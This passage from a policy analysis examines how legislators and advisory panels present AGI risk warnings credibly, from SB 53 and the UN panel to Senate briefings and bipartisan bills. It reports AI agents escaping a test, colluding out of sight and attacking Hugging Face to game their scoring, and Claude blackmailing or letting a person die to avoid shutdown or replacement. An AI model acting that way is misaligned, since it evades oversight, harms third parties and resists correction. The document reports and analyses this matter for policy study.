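The group's most obvious tie to industry was more likely to make it play down AI's risks than exaggerate them. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had just founded an AI company, World Labs, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought the bill. Supporters of SB 1047 had good reason to suspect that Newsom had picked the panel to block similar regulation. But that history made the group's advice more persuasive when it unexpectedly called for more disclosure, third-party testing and whistleblower protections.

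The group took no side on how likely the most extreme risks were. It argued in its draft that if the people who feared them were right, the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely severe. It added that governments needn't wait for a disaster to act, just as nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. An official can use this reasoning without first settling the debate about AGI.

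State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53. The bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its text cites the working group. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 is the clearest case of a panel's advice reaching a politician who had rejected the previous attempt. The advice doesn't fully explain why Newsom signed it, because SB 53 was also a much milder bill than SB 1047, which would have exposed companies to more legal liability and required them to be able to shut their models down. Anthropic supported SB 53, and about two weeks after Newsom signed it, David Sacks accused the company, rather than the panel's scholars, of regulatory capture. A panel can give a governor reasons to sign a law, but it can't stop a company from supporting the law too,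 and critics will usually prefer to attack the company.

### The UN panel and the climate panel's rules

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has the most formal selection process of these panels. Candidates answered an open call, and the secretary-general proposed 40 of them to the assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. They are supposed to summarise research each year without telling governments what to do, and their remit excludes military AI.

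The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. The American vote was no surprise, since Kratsios had told Congress a month earlier that the administration would "continue to push back against global AI governance at the UN", as Lima-Strong recorded. It had little to do with who the scientists were. An American official who cites the panel may lose support, because some listeners will see the UN as one more interested party. The panel's worldwide membership is an advantage in countries that voted for it.

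Bengio leads the international report and sits on the UN panel, and the two draw on largely the same research, so they are not fully independent of each other.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) faced a similar dispute earlier. In 2010, the world's science academies reviewed its procedures after it wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Critics had also attacked its chairman for advising companies with an interest in climate policy, and the panel had no conflict-of-interest policy to judge him by. The reviewers recommended a strict policy, and governments adopted one in 2011.

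The policy requires the panel's leaders, authors and technical staff, and the editors who oversee the review of drafts, to declare interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Colleagues then review the declarations, and anyone with a conflict must resolve it or step down. An author who can't resolve a conflict may still contribute if their expertise is unique and the panel can manage the conflict, but the panel must then disclose it publicly.

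The policy also distinguishes conflict of interest from bias. A scientist who holds a strong opinion but gains nothing personally if it is right has no conflict. The panel deals with strong opinions by choosing authors who disagree with one another.

AI panels could use this distinction. Much of the argument about effective altruism is about people's beliefs, which a disclosure form can't remove. Under the IPCC's approach, a panel would balance Bengio's fear of AI by also appointing a sceptic, but would ask a researcher who owns shares in a lab to sell them or leave. The exception for unique expertise would also help, because unaffiliated experts are scarce.

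The IPCC, however, keeps most of the forms confidential to outsiders, who have to trust the colleagues who review them. This protects the authors' privacy, but an AI panel facing much more suspicion about money would do better to publish a short summary of each author's form. Even good rules may not satisfy opponents. Many politicians who rejected the IPCC's findings before 2011 continued to reject them afterwards.

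### Slow and soft, or restrained and citable

Reaching consensus takes time, and AI can advance before a panel publishes its findings. Work on the first international report ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had beaten earlier systems on hard tests of reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note explaining that progress might be even faster than the report implied. Officials who relied on the main text were therefore already out of date on the day it was published.

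Panels can reduce the delay by publishing in instalments. NSCAI (2020) decided to release recommendations every quarter, because holding its ideas back for a year would "not serve the national interest". The defence act for 2021 became law two months before the commission's final report, so the 19 recommendations in the act must have come from this earlier work. In October 2025, Bengio's group also began to issue short updates between editions. Updates are harder for busy governments and reviewers to check, but a narrow update on new test results needs less negotiation than a report on every risk.

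The complaint that consensus panels are too soft is harder to answer. A group that must agree will tend to leave out whatever its most cautious members won't accept, and sometimes that is the most dangerous possibility. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures excluded any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought the research couldn't yet support an estimate. It stated this in the report, but many people quoted the range without the warning. The most frightening AGI scenarios also have the least settled evidence, so a consensus panel will probably understate them in the same way.

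Defenders reply that restraint makes such a report worth citing, and there is some evidence for this. A bipartisan House task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024. Thirteen months later, under a new president, Obernolte and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the Science Committee, both cited its work at the hearing with Kratsios, and Obernolte used it to argue for government testing of advanced models. Obernolte was promoting his own report, but Babin had less reason to promote it, and neither was likely to cite a report that warned of extinction.

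The US-China commission also shows that bluntness is not enough. Its recommendation on AGI was very bold, but the evidence for it was thin and Congress never funded the programme.

Still, restraint helps only if the report commits its authors to something specific. Tama told the reviewers of his book that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, which suggests most of the task force's 89 had little chance of attention. An official who wants to warn about AGI would get more from a few specific statements. A panel could choose a test of automated AI research and state the score that would worry even its sceptical members. A sceptic who agrees to the threshold in advance can't easily say later that the result doesn't matter. Members who still disagree could each publish a signed numerical estimate of the danger, so readers would see how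 much disagreement the agreed text had hidden.

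## Calling witnesses with no ties to AI companies

A commission can take a year or more to report, but an official can put a witness in front of legislators within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, took about a week to do so in September 2026. Reporters and opponents can also judge a list of speakers before anyone speaks. Much of the argument over Senator Schumer's 2023 invitation to technology executives to come to the Capitol was about the guests. Journalists noticed that no company was on the programme when Sanders announced his briefing.

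Officials who use this practice look for experts with no current job at, investment in or funding from an AI company. These experts may have other ties, including grants from the philanthropies that fund much AI safety work, and critics now look for those too.

### Four kinds of witness

| Witness | Knows best | May gain | Usual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive | Unreleased models and company plans | Rules that suit the company, publicity | Wants to keep competitors out |
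| Former employee | How a lab behaved in private | A new career as a critic, vindication in a dispute | Disgruntled, too junior or out of date |
| Academic | Published research and its weaknesses | Grants, prestige, attention | Hasn't seen the newest models, or depends on a safety funder |
| Independent investigator | One incident or model in detail | More demand for outside investigations | Saw only what the company allowed |

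Executives are hard to replace as witnesses because nobody outside a lab knows as much about its next model. Former employees come closest, but their knowledge goes out of date within months. Resigning from a leading lab to give a warning can cost someone a fortune in salary and shares, though the loss is smaller if they then make a living from warnings.

Academics can assess the published evidence, and most can annoy a company without serious consequences. Critics will say these academics are guessing about models they have never examined. An investigator who has read the records of a particular event isn't open to that objection, but may not know whether the event was typical.

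Some listeners care less about whether a witness has ties to an AI company than about which way those ties might bias the testimony. In early September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he cited three Anthropic researchers who saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Hawley has attacked technology companies for years, but he evidently didn't think working for one disqualified these three. He had taken a very different view of the executives who came to the Senate in 2023.

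### The Schumer forums of 2023

Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums on 13 September 2023 with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. The guests were almost two dozen technology executives, advocates, civil rights figures and labour leaders, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Each had three minutes to speak. All 100 senators could attend, but the forum was closed to the public (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*).

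Hawley refused to attend. He called the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and objected to both the guests and the closed doors. Elizabeth Warren complained that senators were sitting there without asking questions. Schumer replied that Congress needed to hear from experts on such a technical subject (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*).

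Musk told the senators that AI could do great good but was also a danger to civilisation, according to *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023). Eric Schmidt also raised existential risks. But Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI, two months earlier, so a suspicious listener could think he wanted to slow down his rivals. The critics argued about why these people were in the room, and didn't dispute anything Musk or Schmidt had claimed about the danger.

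Confino found that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Zuckerberg, who had released Meta's Llama 2 model for free that July, praised open-source AI. An anonymous attendee told Jalonick and O'Brien that IBM's chief executive had opposed the licensing that other companies favoured. The attendee also thought independent assessments of AI systems had broad support. That recommendation was more credible, because assessments would have burdened many of their supporters.

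The complaint about monopolists fits the first forum much better than the later ones. Schumer held nine forums and three briefings for the whole Senate, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The second forum had 23 experts. One was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI (Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*).

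The eighth forum was about risk. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Schumer's office, lists among the speakers Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It also lists a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which fights most AI regulation. A senator who attended could therefore hear informed people disagree, which is probably more useful than hearing three minutes from each of the richest men in technology. Fortune (2023) reported that Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped run the series, was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement he found about the government's role.

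In May 2024 Schumer's group published a policy roadmap. Its most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, the figure Schmidt's commission had recommended. The group left rules for the most advanced AI to the Senate's committees, and Congress passed none. Anyone who suspected the executives had shaped the outcome could cite the roadmap as evidence, though many academics wanted the research money too.

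### Two former insiders in 2024

A year after the first forum, Richard Blumenthal and Hawley called witnesses who had left the industry. Their Judiciary subcommittee held a public hearing titled "Insiders' Perspectives" on 17 September 2024. The four witnesses included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, who had spent three years on the company's technical staff.

Toner told the senators that the public and AI insiders differed most in their views of AGI. Outsiders tended to think of AGI as science fiction or marketing, while the leading companies were seriously trying to build it. She said many people inside those companies believed that success would be extremely disruptive at best and could at worst lead to human extinction. Saunders thought it plausible that someone would build AGI in as little as three years, and said that nobody knew how to make sure it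 would be safe.

Saunders also said that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models. This was a better use of an insider than the forecast, because many outsiders had opinions about when AGI would arrive, but few could have known about the company's internal security. Investigators could also have checked the claim against the company's records.

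Both witnesses presented their time at OpenAI as a qualification, and Saunders said he had resigned because he lost faith that the company would handle AGI responsibly. A critic could say that both had grievances. Toner had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and left the board after he returned. She also worked at CSET, which relied on Open Philanthropy for funding, and had once worked at Open Philanthropy. The senators had invited her because of her role at OpenAI, but someone worried about philanthropic capture would have cared more about her jobs at CSET and Open Philanthropy.

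Blumenthal accepted the warning. He said that AI as capable as a human was no longer science fiction and repeated a prediction that it would arrive in one to three years. But he and Hawley had proposed licences for advanced AI a year before the hearing, so the witnesses had not changed either senator's mind.

Toner and Saunders had also asked for legal protection for people who report dangers inside AI companies. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to provide it, with Hawley among the co-sponsors. The hearing may have helped, but Grassley had already been defending whistleblowers in other fields for decades.

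### American and Chinese scientists at the Capitol

On 29 April 2026 Sanders hosted a public discussion with four scientists from the United States and China. Tegmark was one of the Americans, and the Chinese speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online. Sanders asked whether warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's were exaggerated. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. All four scientists said the warnings were not overstated, and Tegmark thought the danger was greater than Hinton suggested, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

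Nobody on the panel was there to speak for an AI company, so the usual accusation of capture did not apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still attacked the event, objecting to foreign nationals' role in it. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, quotes his post that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. He was responding to Sanders's call for cooperation with Beijing and did not dispute the scientists' estimates.

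Both Chinese speakers, however, have advised their government on AI, and Xue has led its national committee of experts on AI governance. This doesn't mean that Beijing told them what to say. But an American who suspects that China wants the United States to slow down will expect any Chinese adviser to call AI dangerous, and so will learn little when one does.

Agreement between rivals persuades people when each side concedes something. The Chinese scientists could have been more persuasive by naming a limit that Chinese companies should accept, or a Chinese model that worried them. Sanders could have invited them to do this at the start, right after stating their government roles. Pekingnology's transcript at least lets anyone check what they said.

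The event also had little chance of winning over opponents, because few of them attended. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes an audience of mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

### An outside investigation of a real incident

By September Sanders had better material. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, and on 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

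OpenAI published its own account the same day. The company had only learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

An official can cite this incident without forecasting anything, because it has dates, numbers, a victim and named investigators. It is a case of capable agents cooperating in ways their developers neither intended nor noticed, which many AGI warnings assume might happen. It doesn't show that AGI has arrived or that a future system would escape human control for good.

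The investigators depended on OpenAI for almost everything they saw. The company invited three of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, to its offices for two days. It let them return twice when they found gaps in the data, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

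OpenAI chose the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not study whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the agents. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too.

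OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of these terms. METR stated that it had noted in the report any omissions important to its conclusions. It took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR promotes itself as independent, so it has no obvious reason to admit this unless it is true.

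OpenAI's control over the investigation makes the reassuring parts of the report less credible than the alarming ones. The company had reason to prefer a mild account, so it seems unlikely to have let the investigators invent 700 attacking agents. It is easier to imagine that something worse fell outside the dates or questions the investigation covered.

But some errors could run in the other direction. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of them. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model might have made the agents' behaviour look too innocent, or their teamwork too impressive.

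The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that two other researchers, both outsiders, searched the internet without waiting for an invitation and discovered that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months. OpenAI could not set the dates of their search or edit the results, but the researchers could see only what the agents had left in public.

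Several officials used METR's work within weeks. On 9 September, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter in which he cited the investigation but complained that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit". He also cited researchers' later discovery of nearly 20,000 posts as a sign that the operation was wider than the company had acknowledged. TechSpot reported that he asked OpenAI about the restrictions on the investigators. METR had listed those restrictions itself, which made them easy to ask about.

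OpenAI also found the investigation useful. When Representative Greg Casar asked the company for its logs, it referred him to the work by METR and Redwood, among other documents. In a second letter, Casar's office called the reply "insufficient" because the logs were still missing. A company can offer an outside report instead of the underlying evidence, and an official who has praised the report will find that harder to refuse.

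Congress had begun to react before METR published anything. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch" bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, according to an article posted by Lieu's office. Hawley opened his inquiry in response to OpenAI's August report, which he thought left out too much. METR did not cause the alarm, but it gave officials details of the agents' behaviour that did not come from the company, and a list of what nobody outside the company had yet examined.

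### The briefing of 16 September 2026

Sanders invited Cotra, Hinton and Tegmark to brief senators. In a letter to his colleagues, he promised a discussion of the recent incident and "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). The Next Web contrasted these researchers with the executives of 2023 and described the three as having "no direct stake" in how Congress writes the rules.

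| | First Schumer forum, 2023 | Sanders briefing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Almost two dozen | Three scheduled |
| Company executives | Many | None scheduled |
| Length | Three hours | One hour scheduled |
| Open to the public | No | No |
| Host | The majority leader, with a Republican | One independent senator |

The three speakers were a sensible combination. Hinton was a prestigious academic and also a former insider, who had quit Google so that he could speak freely about AI. Tegmark had spent years explaining the subject to politicians and had already addressed one of Schumer's forums, and Cotra had read the agents' records.

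Sanders kept the closed-door format that Hawley and Warren had disliked in 2023. Senators could ask basic questions without embarrassment, but outsiders couldn't check the answers, as with a classified briefing.

He had also picked speakers whose opinions he knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 qualified experts would be alarmed if the danger were real and 20 if it were not. A senator who starts at 10% and hears from one randomly chosen expert who is alarmed should move to 25%. Three such experts, judging independently, should move the senator to 75%. But if the host invites only experts he already knows are alarmed, the senator should stay at 10%, because the host could have found three of them whether or not the danger was real. The senators could still learn from the evidence the speakers brought, the newest of which was Cotra's.

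There is little public record of which senators came or what they said afterwards. Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, but he was judging an event at which he had been due to speak. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, described the briefing as bipartisan, but that doesn't establish how many Republicans attended or whether any changed their minds.

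A week after the briefing, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). The bill should not be counted as a result of the briefing, because Sanders had suggested such a ban almost two weeks before the senators met (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)).

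A separate AI safety bill, under bipartisan negotiation in the Senate, is a fairer test. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election. The briefing may have kept some senators interested, but it did not keep the negotiations from stalling.

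Executives still had good access to political leaders elsewhere. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that President Trump met the heads of Nvidia, Meta and other companies that same month. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

### Who counts as unaffiliated

The Next Web was right that none of Sanders's speakers had an obvious financial stake in the rules, but each had a history that a critic could use. Cotra had worked for years at Open Philanthropy, where she helped direct its AI safety grants. Hinton had spent a decade at Google. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023), submitted to the 2023 forum, described the Future of Life Institute as "independent". Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, long before he founded xAI, and in 2021 it received cryptocurrency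 worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

Cotra examined the records, but she also took a public position on the Hugging Face attack. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", and said openly that this was her personal view. A sceptical senator who asked for an investigator would have got a campaigner's conclusion along with the findings, and would have had to separate the two.

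Critics object to experts like these partly because a funder can choose people who already share its worries. They also object because the safety field is small and its members move between funders, nonprofits and labs. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board before Toner did. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. An expert who has never worked for a lab may therefore depend on a funder with personal ties to one or, like Moskovitz's charity, a stake in one.

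Critics who see the warnings as publicity for the industry don't have to show that a speaker was paid, because by their argument even one with no ties could be useful to the labs.

The usual reply is that a foundation grant creates different incentives from a lab salary. An employee with shares gets richer if the company sells more, and may lose that wealth by embarrassing it. A grantee gains nothing from the company's sales and is free to attack it, as the Center for AI Safety did when Anthropic was about to go public. A lab also controls the evidence. OpenAI could restrict METR's investigation because it owned the models and the records, whereas a foundation can only withhold money.

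This reply shows that a grant is unlikely to make someone serve a lab, but not that a grant has no effect on AGI warnings. A nonprofit that exists to study catastrophic risks from AI would probably shrink if everyone decided the risks were small. Its funding gives its staff a reason to warn, while a lab employee's shares may give the employee a reason not to. The researcher at Anthropic could therefore be the better witness on the narrow question of whether someone is exaggerating the danger.

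We can check how strong this push is by looking at what grantees publish when their results are undramatic. In July 2025 METR reported an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Opponents of AI regulation readily quoted it. One result can't prove that an organisation is unbiased, but a group that only wanted to frighten Congress would have had little reason to publish this one.

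Before a hearing, officials can describe a witness more honestly by saying "independent of AI companies" instead of "independent", and by naming the main funders of the witness's employer. They can also let a sceptical colleague choose one of the speakers. Sanders could have invited a critic such as Arvind Narayanan, or asked Ted Cruz to pick somebody. If Cruz's choice had agreed with Cotra that the incident was serious, senators would have had much more reason to believe it than if three people Sanders picked had said it.

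## Sharing the warning across parties and narrowing its subject

An official can ask a sceptical colleague to join in the warning. When a Democrat and a Republican warn about AI together, an opponent who alleges capture has to explain why two people with different donors and voters agree. A company or foundation might have influenced one of them, but it is less likely to have influenced both. The warning is most persuasive when the second politician had a reason to stay quiet.

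Many politicians won't talk about AGI because it sounds to them like science fiction or a sales pitch. Officials therefore often warn instead about a danger that both parties already recognise, such as biological weapons, or about competition from China. Narrowing the warning makes it easier to share across parties, so officials tend to do the two together. But a colleague from the other party may then have agreed to something quite different from what worries the official.

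### The House China committee in June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Two Democrats and two Republicans raised AGI or loss of control, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said its rogue machines were a form of AGI. He accused China of "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", but said AI from either country "should not be released until we know it is safe". He promised an AGI Safety Act.

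Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model tried to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" he asked. Jack Clark of Anthropic told him not to worry, because the companies building AI "do this safety research and publish it openly". Clark then said that severe risks could come from Chinese models, because Americans wouldn't hear about such behaviour in them. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

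Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, expected AI systems to do their own research soon, "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He asked how the United States could use this ability while denying it to China, and which red line China must not cross. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the danger starts when an AGI-level system can "build itself and build its successors". Beall didn't limit this to Chinese systems, and Moran replied, "I absolutely agree." Clark added that nobody would want an AI that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor.

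Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country that lost control of its AI, "including our own", could create an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. This was probably the hearing's most direct question about AGI, but her time had run out, so she had to ask for written answers.

All three witnesses had ties that a sceptic could use.

| Witness | Position | Possible interest | Advice on safety |
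|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Mahnken | Head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments | The think tank has taken money from the Pentagon and defence contractors | Move forward responsibly, but don't let fear slow the country down |
| Mark Beall | Head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network | Campaigns on advanced AI for a living | Test for loss of control, and consider a narrow dialogue with China |
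| Jack Clark | Co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic | Gains if Anthropic does well | Fund government testing, but wait before deciding whether to make it mandatory |

Only one member, the Iowa Republican Ashley Hinson, asked about ties. She noted that several senior people at Anthropic had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark, an Anthropic executive, answered that the company had "a simple goal", to win the race and make reliable technology. He did not mention any rules, recusals or shareholdings. Hinson did not press him and went on to ask Beall about Chinese espionage. Clark was able to avoid the question that critics of AGI warnings usually care about most by talking about beating China.

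The members had different politics and donors, but they relied on evidence from the same company. Krishnamoorthi described another test, in which an AI let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced. Both this test and the one that worried Dunn came from Anthropic, and Clark stressed that the company had created extreme situations to produce the behaviour. The results are more credible because Anthropic had little obvious reason to publish embarrassing findings about its own model, but the agreement between the parties added no independent evidence.

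The focus on China also changed how members responded to their fear. Clark said American companies could manage such behaviour, "but we can't manage this in China", although the model in the blackmail experiment was American. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked whether computing power abroad was a risk, and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Mahnken said it absolutely could.

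Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill together that day to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models, but the AGI bill was Krishnamoorthi's own project.

Beall made the best attempt to separate the race against China from the race towards superintelligence. He described the first as commercial and military, and said the second set "humanity against time". He also asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. This let a member who wanted to beat China take AGI seriously without treating it as a purely Chinese problem. Moran's agreement about the red line suggests that the approach can work, at least with the members present.

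### Allies from opposite parties

A year later, Moran and Ted Lieu sponsored the "kill switch" bill, which would require AI companies to give people a way to shut their systems down. Moran's position had shifted somewhat since the hearing, where he wanted government to "get out of the way" of American innovators. Beall publicly supported the bill. He argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed only days before the bill, is a simpler explanation for Moran's shift than the hearing, though the hearing may have prepared him for it.

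Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal kept their warning broad. In September 2025 they introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI and lists loss of control among the dangers to assess. A year later they asked congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The bill is hard to present as a favour to the labs, since it would give the government control over evaluations that the companies now largely run themselves. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election.

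That same week, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an even less likely pair, agreed that AI was dangerous if left unchecked and that Washington was reacting too slowly (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*). Sanders is a democratic socialist and Bannon is a former adviser to President Trump, so a shared donor or party loyalty can't easily explain their agreement.

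But a shared dislike of powerful technology companies could explain why Sanders and Bannon agree. Both men have spent years attacking the rich and well connected, and both might well have warned about the AI labs even if AGI were harmless. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of Hawley and Blumenthal. Two politicians can disagree about taxes, immigration and Trump but share a prejudice about the subject of the warning. Bannon also holds no office, so he couldn't give Sanders a vote in Congress.

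Support from John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was more informative. "I do think that the threats are real," he told Axios (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Trump had called the danger a hoax nine days earlier, so Thune was taking some risk by disagreeing. He also thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. Thune was then negotiating an AI bill, which gave him a reason to make the president sound persuadable but doesn't explain why he wanted a bill.

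Groups outside Congress formed similar alliances. On 16 September, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the liberal group Public Citizen both signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter called the risks of the most advanced AI "plausibly existential" and asked for binding standards set by the government. The Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety also signed, so critics could have pointed to the usual AI safety groups, but the Institute for Family Studies is harder to dismiss as one of them.

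### Cruz and the biological threat

The bill that Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had the most powerful backers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of the motivation. Coxon had warned about human extinction, but Gold reported that Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cruz described the companies' warnings as rent-seeking in the same month.

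Cruz's two positions are consistent. He could believe that the labs were exaggerating the danger of AGI to win protection from competitors, and also that a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen. Governments feared biological and nuclear weapons long before AI companies existed, so Cruz didn't have to trust the labs to believe that such weapons were dangerous.

Narrowing the subject therefore avoided the charge of capture without answering it. Cruz didn't have to withdraw his statements about the companies, and he conceded nothing about AGI. An official who cited his work on the bill as support for an AGI warning would misrepresent him.

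A narrow subject is also easier to investigate. Testers can check whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous step in making a pathogen, and biologists with no stake in AI can judge the answer. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a future AGI would resist human control.

Klobuchar, another sponsor, described the bill more broadly than Cruz did. She spoke of "the risks posed by AI systems" and wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the draft would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block some unsafe models, though companies could challenge those decisions in court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic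 Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

This kind of vagueness helps hold an alliance together, but only until the sponsors have to agree on a text. By 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was reporting a dispute over how far the bill should go. At the end of the month Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up the bill until after the election, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

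### Dangers that a narrow bill can miss

An earlier Senate bill shows how officials can narrow a warning. Testimony about existential risks had frightened Mitt Romney in 2023. In December 2024, he and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, the bill dealt "exclusively" with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to protect advanced models against misuse by foreign adversaries.

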